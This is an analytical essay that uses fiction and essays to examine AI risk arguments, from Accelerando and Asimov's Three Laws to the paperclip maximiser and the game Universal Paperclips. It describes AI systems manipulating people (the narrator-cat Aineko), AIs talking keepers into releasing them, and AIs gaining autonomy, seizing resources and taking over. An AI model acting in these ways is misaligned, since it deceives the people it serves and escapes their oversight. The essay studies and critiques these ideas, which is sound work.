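In the novel's 2010s, 45,000 babies are born each day, adding 10^23 MIPS of brainpower. Factories make 30 million microprocessors a day, which add the same amount. Within ten months, machines will be adding more than births do. About ten years after that, the solar system will reach one MIPS per gram of matter, which Stross sets as the threshold of the singularity. By about 2020 there are ten processors for every person, and the number doubles every fourteen months.

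In the fourth decade, nine billion humans supply 10^28 MIPS and the machines around them 10^33. Growth stalls in the fifth decade at about a thousand MIPS per gram, because nearly all the matter in the solar system is still in planets. Mercury is then dismantled and turned into a cloud of solar-powered computers, with Venus next, and the growing swarm reaches 10^42 MIPS. Stross estimates this could run a billion civilisations as complex as the one that existed just before.

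People benefit from it for a while. Eight in ten join the new order, their minds extended by swarms of software, and a planetary immune system that grew out of the World Health Organization contains a million outbreaks of runaway self-copying machines. But in the sixth decade self-aware corporations overtake humanity. By the eighth, a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 has replaced capitalism, and nobody can really take part without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) calls this Stross's funniest idea, because Economics 2.0 later eats the conscious beings who started it, or perhaps uses them as currency.

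By the ninth decade, Earth is the only inner planet left, and it will be dismantled next. Refugees live on giant balloons in Saturn's atmosphere and argue about how far to flee from the Vile Offspring, their name for the posthuman minds nearer the sun. In the last chapter, set centuries later, humans live comfortably in habitats around brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine as ordinary stars do.

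The bulletins in *Accelerando* give precise figures, but these aren't measurements. Dividing 10^23 MIPS by 45,000 babies gives about 2 × 10^18 MIPS per brain, or 2 × 10^24 instructions a second, which is about a billion times higher than a common estimate of around 10^15. The real world had roughly 365,000 births a day when Stross was writing. The date at which new machines add more processing power than newborns depends on both the power of each brain and the number of births.

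The slow pace of the takeoff in *Accelerando* is also a stipulation. Computing power in the novel grows mainly by turning planets into hardware, which takes decades, whereas the Blight in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* needs only an old archive and somewhere to run. If AI can speed up its own research on a fixed stock of chips, as Eth and Davidson think it might, a takeoff would not have to wait for new hardware.

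### What the blogger took from it

The blogger is addressing people who hope for a "d/acc" (defensive acceleration) world, in which defensive technology keeps up with offensive technology, no power can overrun the others, and something like a normal economy carries on. The post isn't about optimists who instead expect to use controlled AI to work out how to align a superintelligence, which would then end the danger for good.

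The argument goes roughly like this, though the blogger leaves the last two steps to the reader:

1. People who hope for a d/acc world picture only its early years, which still feel familiar.
2. *Accelerando* follows such a world into its later stages.
3. The novel is about as hopeful as a world of this kind can coherently be, unless somebody builds a powerful friendly AI that sets up permanent safeguards.
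4. In the novel, humans lose the solar system.
5. So people who hope for such a world should expect to do no better than that.

Step 3 is the most doubtful because it claims that nothing better is possible, which one example can't establish. A well-worked-out story can show that an outcome is possible, as Lewis meant his example of the dignified beggar to illustrate. The blogger presents the claim as a personal judgment, writing that the novel is about as optimistic as "feels plausibly coherent to me".

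The post also gives several caveats about the book. Stross wasn't campaigning for a political outcome, but his wish to tell a good story that humans could follow is still a source of bias. Some plot elements don't follow from anything known to be true, and many details are too specific for a novelist in 2001 to have got right. The dates are also too early. The blogger places the first chapter in the 2010s and thinks most of its technology only just exists now.

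The bias towards a good story matters most at the end. Because the book is a family saga, some Macxes have to be around in the last chapter, whether or not they would be in reality. The blogger doubts that humans would survive as well as they do in the book.

### Stross's reply

Stross commented that the book is "a lot less optimistic" than the blogger thought. He wrote that its narrator is Aineko, an advanced AI that looks like a pet because that makes people easier to manipulate. In his account, most of humanity is dead by chapter 8, the human survivors in the last chapter are only simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons, and human-style minds can't really survive the future he described. The blogger replied that they hadn't known this, or had perhaps forgotten it. Stross had already described the book in similarly dark terms on his own blog in 2013.

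Some of this is plainly in the text. In *Survivor*, Stross's last chapter, Aineko tells Manfred and his ex-wife Pamela that it split them up because a contented Manfred did less work, and that raising generations of Macxes has been "a good hobby". A reader at Kara.Reviews also concluded that the cat manipulates the characters throughout. There is much less evidence for the simulation. Pamela says that posthumans can model a human mind accurately, including its inner states, and Manfred asks whether their memories are real. Aineko says they are, but Manfred suspects that it chose every word for effect. The chapter never establishes whether the habitat they are standing in exists.

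Lewis's account starts from worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact. An author's comment twenty years later isn't part of that story, though it may prompt readers to reread for hints they missed. By that standard, the manipulation is true in *Accelerando*, and the simulation is at best an open question.

But if Stross is right about the narrator, Lewis's test becomes hard to apply, because a manipulative AI may not be telling the story as known fact. Readers could then be sure only that Aineko tells it this way. Anyone who rejects the comfortable ending because Aineko is unreliable would also have to doubt the computing figures and the death of most of humanity, which come from the same source.

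The blogger's argument doesn't depend on which reading is right. It requires only a world that the blogger can examine and judge to be as hopeful as such worlds get, and a half-remembered version with real survivors is enough. Stross's correction doesn't strengthen the argument, even though it puts the optimists' best case close to extinction. The blogger made the judgement in step 3 about the version with real survivors, and that version is as coherent as it was before Stross commented. Stross showed that his novel is less hopeful than the blogger's version of it, but that doesn't settle how hopeful a coherent world can be.

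The correction shows what Stross thinks would happen to people in such a world, but that is weak evidence about the real one, as he would probably agree. In a November 2023 remark reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that science fiction authors are "not futurists" but "entertainers". His expectations have also changed. When the novel came out, according to HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, he told an interviewer that people could take mature nanotechnology by the late twenty-first century "as a given". In the 2025 comments he called current AI a hype bubble and was "pretty certain" that it would burst within a few months, but AI has advanced very quickly since then.

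### Why nobody leaves

The humans of the last chapter have somewhere to live because the posthuman minds mostly don't pursue them. A commenter found the novel's explanation that advanced civilisations prefer to stay near their star, "where the bandwidth is high and latency is low". Latency is the delay before a message arrives.

Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross the Earth's orbit. A mind that runs a million times faster than a human one would experience that as a billion seconds, or 32 years. A message to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years, which would feel like eight and a half million to the same mind. Emigrants would soon have little in common with the people they left. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* describes a mild version of this in human history, in which languages and cultures split as groups spread out, while horses, books and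 the printing press helped hold them together.

The commenter also remembered an economic reason. Agents in Economics 2.0 live so fast that leaving the market even briefly is close to suicide. Sending a probe to another star is also unprofitable, because the economy will have changed a billion times before the probe arrives.

This explains at most why the fastest minds stay. Bayesian Investor (2005), reviewing the novel in the year it came out, granted that the cleverest beings would want to stick to the most popular places, but asked why the many moderately intelligent ones hadn't colonised the galaxy. Beings like the uploaded lobsters, which help settle space early in the book, have little to tie them to this solar system. Twenty years later the LessWrong blogger raised the same objection, adding that a single expansionist lineage is enough to threaten all the available matter. Surely somebody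 would rather rule an empty star system than live in the slums of a crowded one, as the Pilgrims preferred a wilderness to England.

The novel isn't consistent about whether anyone spreads through space. In chapter 6, Stross describes a network of communication devices that copy themselves from one brown dwarf to the next across the galaxy, and the last chapter mentions intelligences the size of galaxies.

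The commenter who recalled the economic reason didn't believe it either. They argued that even if every advanced mind cared only about the next moment, it might still buy a contract whose value depends on another contract a moment later, which depends on a third, and so on down to a claim on the distant star. Human traders already do something like this. Someone who plans to hold a mining share for an hour will pay for a mine that opens in ten years, because the next buyer will pay for it too. The commenter noted that this is a problem for AI safety, because making an AI short-sighted may not stop it from working towards distant goals.

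Every contract in the chain has to be honored, though. If each contract lasts a minute and the voyage takes ten years, the chain has about 5.3 million contracts. For the claim to keep even half its value, the chance of default on each one must stay below about one in 7.6 million. An economy that keeps replacing its own rules may not be that reliable. The contracts therefore address short-sightedness but not instability. The pioneer who wants an empty star system avoids both problems because he doesn't need a buyer.

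Minds that stay at home are also useful to the plot, because they leave the Macxes a place to live and offer an answer to the Fermi paradox. One of Stross's characters ponders this puzzle, why no alien civilisation has visited Earth, in chapter 6. In the real world, the lack of any sign of aliens is evidence that expansionist civilisations are rare, at least nearby, but it fits equally well with there being no alien civilisations at all.

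Step 3 is odd because the blogger recommends *Accelerando* as about the most hopeful coherent world of its kind, then rejects as unrealistic the feature that provides much of the hope. Dropping that feature makes the outlook worse, which fits the blogger's conclusion. But the outlook gets worse because one expansionist lineage is enough, and that claim doesn't depend on the novel.

### The same conclusion, mostly without the novel

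A later post by the same blogger, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues directly for the conclusion that the first post drew from fiction. The blogger grants that superintelligence is fairly likely to be somewhat nice, that experiments on near-human AI give useful warning, and that people use AI they can control to build defences against a runaway. Alignment, however, is never fully solved. The blogger still guesses that most biological humans die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and counts some grimmer ways of being uploaded towards that total.

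The reasoning comes largely from the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and some lineages will want to take as much as they can. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed matter, and other lineages have taken or are competing for the rest of the universe. No authority is strong enough to impose limits. Natural selection then favours whichever minds gather the most resources, and kindness to slow biological neighbours uses up resources. Hanson calls the present the "dream time", because for a few centuries wealth has grown faster than population, and people can do things that don't help them compete.

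A rough calculation shows why this could take decades rather than millennia. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a grabby lineage, and that lineage grows 10% more per generation than the others. It will equal them in number when 1.1^n = 10^6, after about 145 generations. That takes about 3,600 years if a generation lasts 25 years, but less than three years if it lasts a week.

Commenters questioned several steps of the argument. One pointed out that if a region of space can have an unbeatable defence, the people inside it would survive, even though they would lose the rest of the universe. Another thought that the argument didn't need evolution at all, since a large enough gap in power would be disastrous for most people even with humans in charge. The blogger also suggested that the AIs might see where selection is heading and agree to stop it. The blogger conceded that this would work,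 but only if they agreed while AIs that still cared about the outcome were dominant. Such minds live so fast that a delay of one year might mean hundreds or thousands of years of change.

The second post replaces the Macx family as its example with the conquest of Native American land and the partition of Africa. These events happened, so they can support a general claim about how strong groups treat weak ones, though an AI may differ from a colonial government in ways that matter. The blogger still quotes *Accelerando* twice, on the immune system that contains the outbreaks and on Earth's failing biosphere decades later, and retells a 2018 post's anecdote about a computer game. The argument doesn't depend on these passages. It rests mostly on Hanson's reasoning, and the blogger had complained in the first post that the novel doesn't grapple with it.

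This is a slightly unfair test of whether the blogger needed the novel, since the same person wrote both posts with the novel in mind. The range of 10 to 80 years is also suspect because the post doesn't derive it, although the blogger calls the upper end very unrealistic. In *Accelerando*, about seventy years pass between the time when new machines start adding more computing power than newborn babies and the flight from Earth.

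## Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

In the slow takeoff that the LessWrong blogger feared, no authority was strong enough to hold the machines back. Isaac Asimov's robot stories put the restraint inside the machine. With a few exceptions, his robots have brains built around three rules, which in paraphrase are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
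3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Roger Clarke, who has examined what it would take to implement the laws, dates them to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Asimov was tired of the stock plot in which a robot turns on its maker, and wanted to write about sensibly designed robots. Much later he added a Zeroth Law, which outranks the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by failing to act, let humanity come to harm. One of his robots admits that in practice it could never decide what the Zeroth Law required, because humanity, unlike an individual person, is an abstraction.

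Some people who argue about AI treat the laws as a first draft of a safety design. Others cite the stories as proof that rules can't make a machine safe, because so many of the plots are about the laws going wrong.

### Why Speedy goes round in circles

All three laws first appeared together in "Runaround" (1942), in which two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. As The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts, a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy Speedy. The robot retreats until the danger fades, then heads back towards the gas to follow the order, and ends up circling. The men finally put themselves in danger and tell Speedy that they will die without the selenium. The First Law then takes effect and ends the circling.

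As written, the laws give Speedy no reason to hesitate. The Second Law outranks the Third, so a robot under orders should walk into the gas. Asimov created the deadlock by adding two details. One of the men had given the order casually, which made it weak, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was so expensive. The laws in this story therefore work more like opposing forces than like a ranking. The order pulls Speedy in with constant strength, the danger pushes it back harder the closer it gets, and at some distance the two balance. The story exposes a fault only in a robot that weighs its laws against one another, and only with the weights Asimov picked.

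Asimov also stipulates that robots can't knowingly break the laws. His puzzles depend on this, because readers couldn't work out why a robot was misbehaving if it might be ignoring its rules. Engineers have to choose good rules and also get a system to follow them. Asimov's stipulation removes the second problem, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a neural network that learned its behaviour from data will follow its rules.

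### Making the First Law precise

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni tried to use Asimov's First Law in the design of "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In one of their examples, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni took from Asimov the idea that avoiding harm should come before obeying orders, and asked what a planning program would need to apply it.

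They have the user list conditions for the softbot to respect, rather than defining harm in general. Each condition C comes in one of two strengths. W0 is the state of the world when the order arrives, and W1 to Wn are the states after each step of the softbot's plan.

- *dont-disturb(C)*: if C is true in W0, it must stay true in every state from W1 to Wn.
- *restore(C)*: if C is true in W0, it must be true again in Wn, unless the order itself requires C to be false.

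A *dont-disturb* condition overrides orders, and an order overrides a *restore* condition. The softbot therefore refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete files that aren't on tape, but it carries out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

Before adding an action to its plan, the softbot compares each of the action's effects with each condition. Deleting a paper would violate the rule about files that aren't on tape, so the softbot must either copy the paper to tape first or look for another plan. The check is quick because the work grows only with the number of effects times the size of the conditions.

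The definitions specify several things that Asimov's sentence leaves open, including the baseline for violations. The softbot must not create new violations, but it needn't repair old ones, so a private file that was already readable by everyone can stay that way. This baseline usefully ensures that *dont-disturb* conditions never contradict one another, because a softbot that does nothing satisfies them all.

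Weld and Etzioni simplified the problem by assuming that the softbot knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has fully predictable effects. They had no efficient way to limit how much of a resource the softbot may use up, since finding the plan that uses the least might mean examining every plan. They also left out the second half of the First Law, the duty to prevent harm, which they called "fraught with difficulties". A softbot that polices other people's actions doesn't know their goals, and might tidy up while they are still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

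They could make the First Law precise only as a ban on damaging listed things. Whoever wrote the list still had to decide what counted as harm. A softbot with only the rule about tape backups could delete a backed-up program that its user needs in an hour. The argument doesn't depend on Asimov's plots, and the disk example would be just as persuasive to someone who had never heard of him.

### From the stories to the failure of rules

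Clarke, by contrast, concluded that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov started from, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot.

The number of failures in Asimov's stories is almost no evidence that the laws would fail in a real machine. A robot that fetches selenium and comes home without trouble doesn't make a story, so Asimov needed the laws to misfire whether or not they would really work. The misfires were about equally likely either way, so by Yudkowsky's measure they provide close to zero bits of evidence. The happy endings are no better, since Asimov also wanted likeable robots and a series he could continue. He didn't think his stories had refuted the laws. He called the laws the only way for rational people to deal with robots, and compared them to the expectation that any tool should be safe, do its job and last.

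A single failure can still count if it works as a counterexample. A tester who crashes a program with one strange input has found a fault, however long the search took. A fictional failure works this way only if it follows from the rules and from realistic circumstances. The failure in "Runaround" doesn't qualify because it depends on special weights given to the laws. "Little Lost Robot" comes closer. Its characters work for short periods in radiation that is safe for them but ruins robots. Because a person might forget to leave in time, the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues, so the owners have some robots built without the duty to prevent harm. The robot expert Susan Calvin points out that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch it, and then decide not to.

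Both arguments are good, and they would be just as good without the story. They show that the clause causes problems and that deleting it causes different ones, but a story about three particular rules can't show that every possible rule fails.

### Where the duty to prevent harm leads

The case against the laws is stronger when it doesn't rely on the plots of Asimov's stories. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year. A robot that could stop all driving but didn't would be allowing those people to come to harm through inaction, which the First Law forbids. Ordering it not to interfere wouldn't help, because the Second Law requires obedience only when an order doesn't conflict with the First.

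The First Law's inaction clause sets no minimum level of risk, so it covers heart disease from ice cream, falls from climbing and the dangers of childbirth. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a robot could always do something more to make harm very slightly less likely, so a robot that treats this as its duty would never get to the other two laws. If harm means bodily injury, the safest arrangement is to keep every human being in a padded room on a controlled diet. The robots would also have to prevent pregnancy, so there would be no next generation. Robots with a similar instruction come close to this in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), where they guard people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do.

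Locking people up to protect them also harms them, so whether the First Law permits it depends on how harm is defined. If harm means distress, the robots can drug people until they are content. If losing one's freedom is a harm in itself, the First Law forbids the robots both to confine people and to leave them free to get hurt. A robot would then have to weigh freedom against injury, and the law gives no method for doing so. Confinement therefore follows from the First Law combined with a narrow definition of harm, which the law doesn't rule out, and not from the law alone.

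The Three Laws can produce conflicts even when their terms have their ordinary meanings. If two people are drowning and the robot can reach only one, it cannot protect both, as the First Law requires. The Second Law has no rule for choosing between opposite orders from two people.

People handle such duties by limiting them. A lifeguard has to rescue swimmers at one beach during working hours, and needn't stop anyone from smoking. Someone could similarly limit a robot's duty to serious and immediate danger, to people in its care, and to cases where a competent adult hasn't refused help. Each limit requires judgement and makes the rules longer. These objections therefore defeat three short laws that allow no exceptions, but they don't rule out longer and more qualified rules.

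### Scoring models on science fiction

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton have since used fiction to generate many such rules. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list 824 works in which an AI or robot makes an important decision. Most are films, series and novels, but 95 are science books. The model relied on what it had learned in training and was not given the text of the works. For each decision, it described the situation, gave the machine's choice and wrote better and worse alternatives, which produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

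The model also wrote over 13,000 rules meant to prevent the bad choices. The researchers combined samples of these into "constitutions" and had the model check each rule for ethical problems and amend it. One rule, from Karel Čapek's robot-revolt play *R.U.R.*, allowed violence against humans in immediate self-defence. The model identified this as a loophole, and its amendments eventually ruled out self-defence that carries any risk to a person.

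The scoring used a much smaller set of 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and "Runaround". Three people marked each answer as desirable or undesirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers. The researchers asked it whether each answer was desirable or, when they gave it a constitution, whether the answer broke the rules. They repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

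| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by the model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The machines in the stories made the choice that people wanted only 21.2% of the time.

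The 95.8% score belongs to an edited version of Asimov's laws, not to rules that the model drew from the 824 works. The higher score looks more like luck than an improvement. It is only nine answers better than the unedited laws, it was the best result among many constitutions, and after five or ten rounds of amendment the Three Laws were back at 91.0%. The unedited laws also did no better than the single line about humanity, which suggests that the model's own moral judgment mostly determined its answers in the ordinary test.

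The rules matter more in the second test. "Do what is best for humanity" is little use to a model that has reversed the meaning of "best", whereas a rule against leaving a fenced area still means the same thing. But the constitution that performed best is over 300,000 characters long, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to read and check it.

### Judging an answer and acting on it

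The 21.2% score is a poor standard for judging real models. Writers pick bad decisions because these make plots, so the low score largely reflects what stories are about. The fictional machines are also scored on what they did, while Gemini is scored on sorting other people's answers into good and bad. For example, Gemini gets credit for saying that a defence computer shouldn't launch its missiles, though it doesn't control any missiles itself.

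The questions are also easier than the stories. Counting only unanimous answers removes the dilemmas that divide people. In one question based on "Runaround", the raters disagreed about whether the robot should press on through the danger or retreat for good, so neither answer counted, even though the plot depends on that choice. In another question based on the same story, the model had reversed the order of the Second and Third Laws. A model trained on *2001* has already learned which decisions its audience deplored, and removing the names doesn't change that.

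The results count against one picture of dangerous AI, familiar from stories about orders taken literally, in which the machine has no idea that people would object. Gemini 1.5 Pro could usually tell when they would. Sermanet and colleagues go further and conclude that modern AI doesn't misread instructions, the most common cause of bad decisions in the fiction they surveyed. Their test can't establish that, because knowing what people want is necessary for reliably acting on it but not sufficient; a person can pass a written driving test and still speed. To learn how a model behaves, researchers have to give it a task, some tools and a reason to cut corners, and then watch what it does. The paper lists deception and hidden goals among the problems it doesn't address.

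The constitutions that AI companies write for their models also work differently from Asimov's laws. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the results become training data. The principles shape what the model tends to do but, unlike Asimov's laws, don't guarantee it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models runs to dozens of pages, explains its reasons and relies mostly on judgement. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict Claude's own actions but don't oblige it to stop others, so they have no counterpart to Asimov's clause about inaction. Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by declining to act, as is also true of Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* conditions.

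## The monkey's paw and the paperclip maximiser

Asimov gave his robots laws to stop them from doing harm, whatever people asked of them. In an older kind of story, the request itself leads to harm because it is carried out exactly as worded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish on a dried paw for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills their son at the factory where he works, and the company gives them £200 in compensation.

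In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener used the monkey's paw in an argument about computers. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was writing about machines that learn, such as draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

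### Wiener's argument without the magic

Wiener also retells the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. Next to it he puts a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Without the magic, the argument goes like this:

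1. People give a machine a purpose, but their description of it leaves things out.
2. The machine pursues the purpose as described.
3. It works so fast, or so irrevocably, that people can't find out what is going wrong in time to intervene.
4. So they had better be sure beforehand that they have described what they want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Much depends on step 3. Wiener compares people in this position to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand, even though his muscles work, because he no longer senses his body's position. An off switch is of little use to such people because they don't know when to press it. But an owner who walked through the warehouse once a week would have stopped the bottle machine long before he went bankrupt.

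Wiener's best example, a machine that directs a nuclear war, doesn't need a fable. The machine would have to learn from war games, since enough practice in real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and sacrifice the country. AI developers face a milder form of this problem whenever they can't measure what they want and train a model on a score instead.

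Wiener says that such tales assume magic is literal-minded. That is true of the broom, but the paw's spell is also meant to harm. In Jacobs's story, a holy man cast it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow. The family could have received £200 in many ways, and the spell provides it through the son's death. A machine indifferent to the family would have no reason to choose that over a forgotten savings account. Wiener's argument requires only a badly described purpose and a fast machine, so a reader who pictures the paw will expect more malice than it requires.

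### A wish machine with no mind

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a wish-granter, the Outcome Pump, that can't be malicious because it has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner, who uses a wheelchair, can't go in to rescue her. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

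If the owner rules out explosions, his mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a Regret Button, and it avoids almost every future in which someone presses the button. But a burning beam crushes the owner before he can reach the button, so the device doesn't avoid that future. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, because nobody can foresee which values will matter on the route the device takes. He makes an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent.

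The device's behaviour depends heavily on how steeply the probability that it lets an outcome stand rises with distance. An outcome's final chance is proportional to its ordinary chance multiplied by that probability. Suppose a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her 90 metres. If the probability of letting an outcome stand is proportional to distance, the explosion gets three times the weight but starts out 100 times less likely, so the firefighter's rescue remains more likely by about 33 to 1. If every extra ten metres instead makes an outcome ten times more likely to stand, the extra 60 metres multiply the explosion's weight by a million, and the explosion becomes more likely by 10,000 to 1.

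The same careless wish leads to an ordinary rescue if the device optimises weakly and to a disaster if it optimises strongly. The story is persuasive about very strong optimisers, but it can't show how strongly a real AI system will optimise.

In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected AI to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the machine in the story isn't an AI. The essay is about how much someone would have to build into an AI's aims, and an AI could predict human values very well without sharing them.

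### What Bostrom wrote about paperclips

Nick Bostrom's best-known example doesn't mention owners telling an AI to make paperclips, though people often retell it that way. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he first mentions paperclips when arguing that artificial minds needn't have human motives. A superintelligence could exist only to serve humanity, or it could have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. He later returns to the example to show what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

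The mistake could be of two kinds. In an outer alignment failure, developers give the AI the wrong goal, as the couple did with the paw. In an inner alignment failure, the AI ends up with a different goal from the one they gave it. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry, reports that many readers assumed the outer kind. Yudkowsky, whom the Alignment Forum credits with the first mention of the idea, has since said that he meant it to illustrate the inner kind. The new name, which refers to tiny molecular squiggles, makes it harder to imagine that somebody asked for them. Bostrom's sentence about a programming mistake fits either kind, but a machine that does exactly what it was told fits only the outer kind.

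### Three claims in one example

The paperclip maximiser combines three claims:

- Any goal can go with high intelligence. Bostrom later called this the orthogonality thesis.
- Most goals reward gaining resources, whatever else they involve. This is known as instrumental convergence.
- The system is strong enough to succeed.

The example illustrates the claim about goals well because it counters the habit of assuming that anything so clever would find paperclips silly. It doesn't prove the claim, because we can imagine such a mind without knowing whether anyone could build one or, if they could, how often ordinary training would produce one. Bostrom says only that such a mind "seems perfectly possible".

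The example also illustrates the claim about resources, though paperclips make that claim look easier to establish than it is. Paperclips are made of matter, so the machine can turn every extra tonne of steel into more of them. The goal is also unlimited. If it were only a thousand paperclips, the machine would have much less use for the Earth. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that even then the machine could never be completely certain it had reached its target, and might go on acquiring resources so that it could keep counting. That follows if certainty is its only aim. A machine that settles for 99% certainty, or that also aims to limit its use of steel, will stop.

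Bostrom assumes the claim about strength in the example, but he argues for it elsewhere in the paper. He says the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone and could invent powerful technologies, so it would "quite possibly" have no rival. If there were a hundred systems of similar strength, a paperclip maximiser would probably have to buy its steel instead of seizing it. Bostrom adds that even a system confined to a text screen might talk its keepers into releasing it, and cites preliminary experimental evidence. The experiment was a role-play with Yudkowsky as the AI, so the evidence concerns one person persuading another.

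### Universal Paperclips

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, who teaches game design at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI. It consists almost entirely of buttons and numbers. According to *2017*, an essay from a series on the history of text games, two million people had played it by the time Lantz discussed its success in an interview.

The player starts by clicking a button that makes one paperclip, then sets a price and buys wire and machines that do the clicking. *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (Schmalzer, 2019) describes how computing resources appear after 2,000 clips, but how much computing the AI may have depends on how far humans trust it. It earns trust by doing them favours, such as curing cancer and solving global warming. *2017* lists some of the rewards, including 20 points of trust for curing male baldness and 12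 for world peace.

With enough trust and processing power, the player can release the HypnoDrones, and the game displays the message "Full autonomy obtained". In the second stage, drones and solar-powered factories consume the Earth. The game gives the planet 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, which is close to its real mass. In the third stage, probes that copy themselves spread through the universe. At the end, the AI takes itself apart for material and the player makes the last clips by hand, bringing the total to about 3 × 10^55.

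Lantz had to turn the claim about strength into rules, and the rules give the player most of that strength automatically. Research always works once the player has spent the required resources. Humans never investigate, withdraw their trust or try to switch the AI off, and no other AI competes on Earth. Most importantly, the player never learns how the HypnoDrones work, although the whole takeover depends on them. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes their method as "never-revealed, but extremely potent". Schmalzer attributes the omission to the AI's point of view, since the screen shows only what helps to make paperclips. That is a good reason for a game to leave the method out, but it also means that players can complete the takeover several times without seeing how an AI could do it.

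Yudkowsky praised the game because its AI patiently waits until it is ready before releasing its drones. But the rules don't let players release the drones until the conditions are right, so an impatient player can't lose by trying too early.

Lantz makes a more modest claim for the game, that it lets players feel "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Intelligent people in the real world did stay up late to make a meaningless number rise. This only weakly supports the claim about goals, because the players had other goals and eventually stopped playing.

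In the game, some of the AI's own probes are lost to "value drift", abandoning paperclips and fighting the AI. This goes against Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence with a clearly defined top goal wouldn't change it, since doing so would make that goal harder to reach. *2017* reproduces a screen on which 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion probes, about 8%, have been lost this way. The game needed an enemy for its last stage, so the figure isn't a forecast. Still, an AI that spread through copies of itself would have to keep them loyal, and Bostrom's argument about a single mind doesn't cover that.

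### Chiang's companies and Alexander's reply

Some reviewers took *Universal Paperclips* as a game about capitalism. Two months after its release, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a similar reading of the fear behind the game in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang observes that technology companies already pursue growth in this way and ignore the damage. He argues that superintelligence is such a vague idea that people could just as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician proving theorems nobody can follow, and that technologists imagine a ruthless monopolist because that is what they know.

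He also finds it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the ability to consider this insight, and says that companies lack it too, because markets don't reward the people in charge for using it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts the comparison but denies that it counts against the fear. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he writes, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He thinks anyone can find such resemblances anywhere, and offers a mock theory that explains black holes by Einstein's wish to take resources from the humanities. He also disputes the history, arguing that the worry came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

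Alexander is right that the source of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, which was Reichenbach's point about discovery and justification. But Chiang also asked why anyone should expect a ruthless maximiser and not a harmless mathematician, and Alexander's post mostly leaves that question to an older FAQ. Several commenters noticed this, and one answered that a sufficiently powerful mathematician would want everyone's atoms for a bigger brain, which repeats the claim about resources. This assumes that the mathematician wants as many theorems as possible and can get the atoms.

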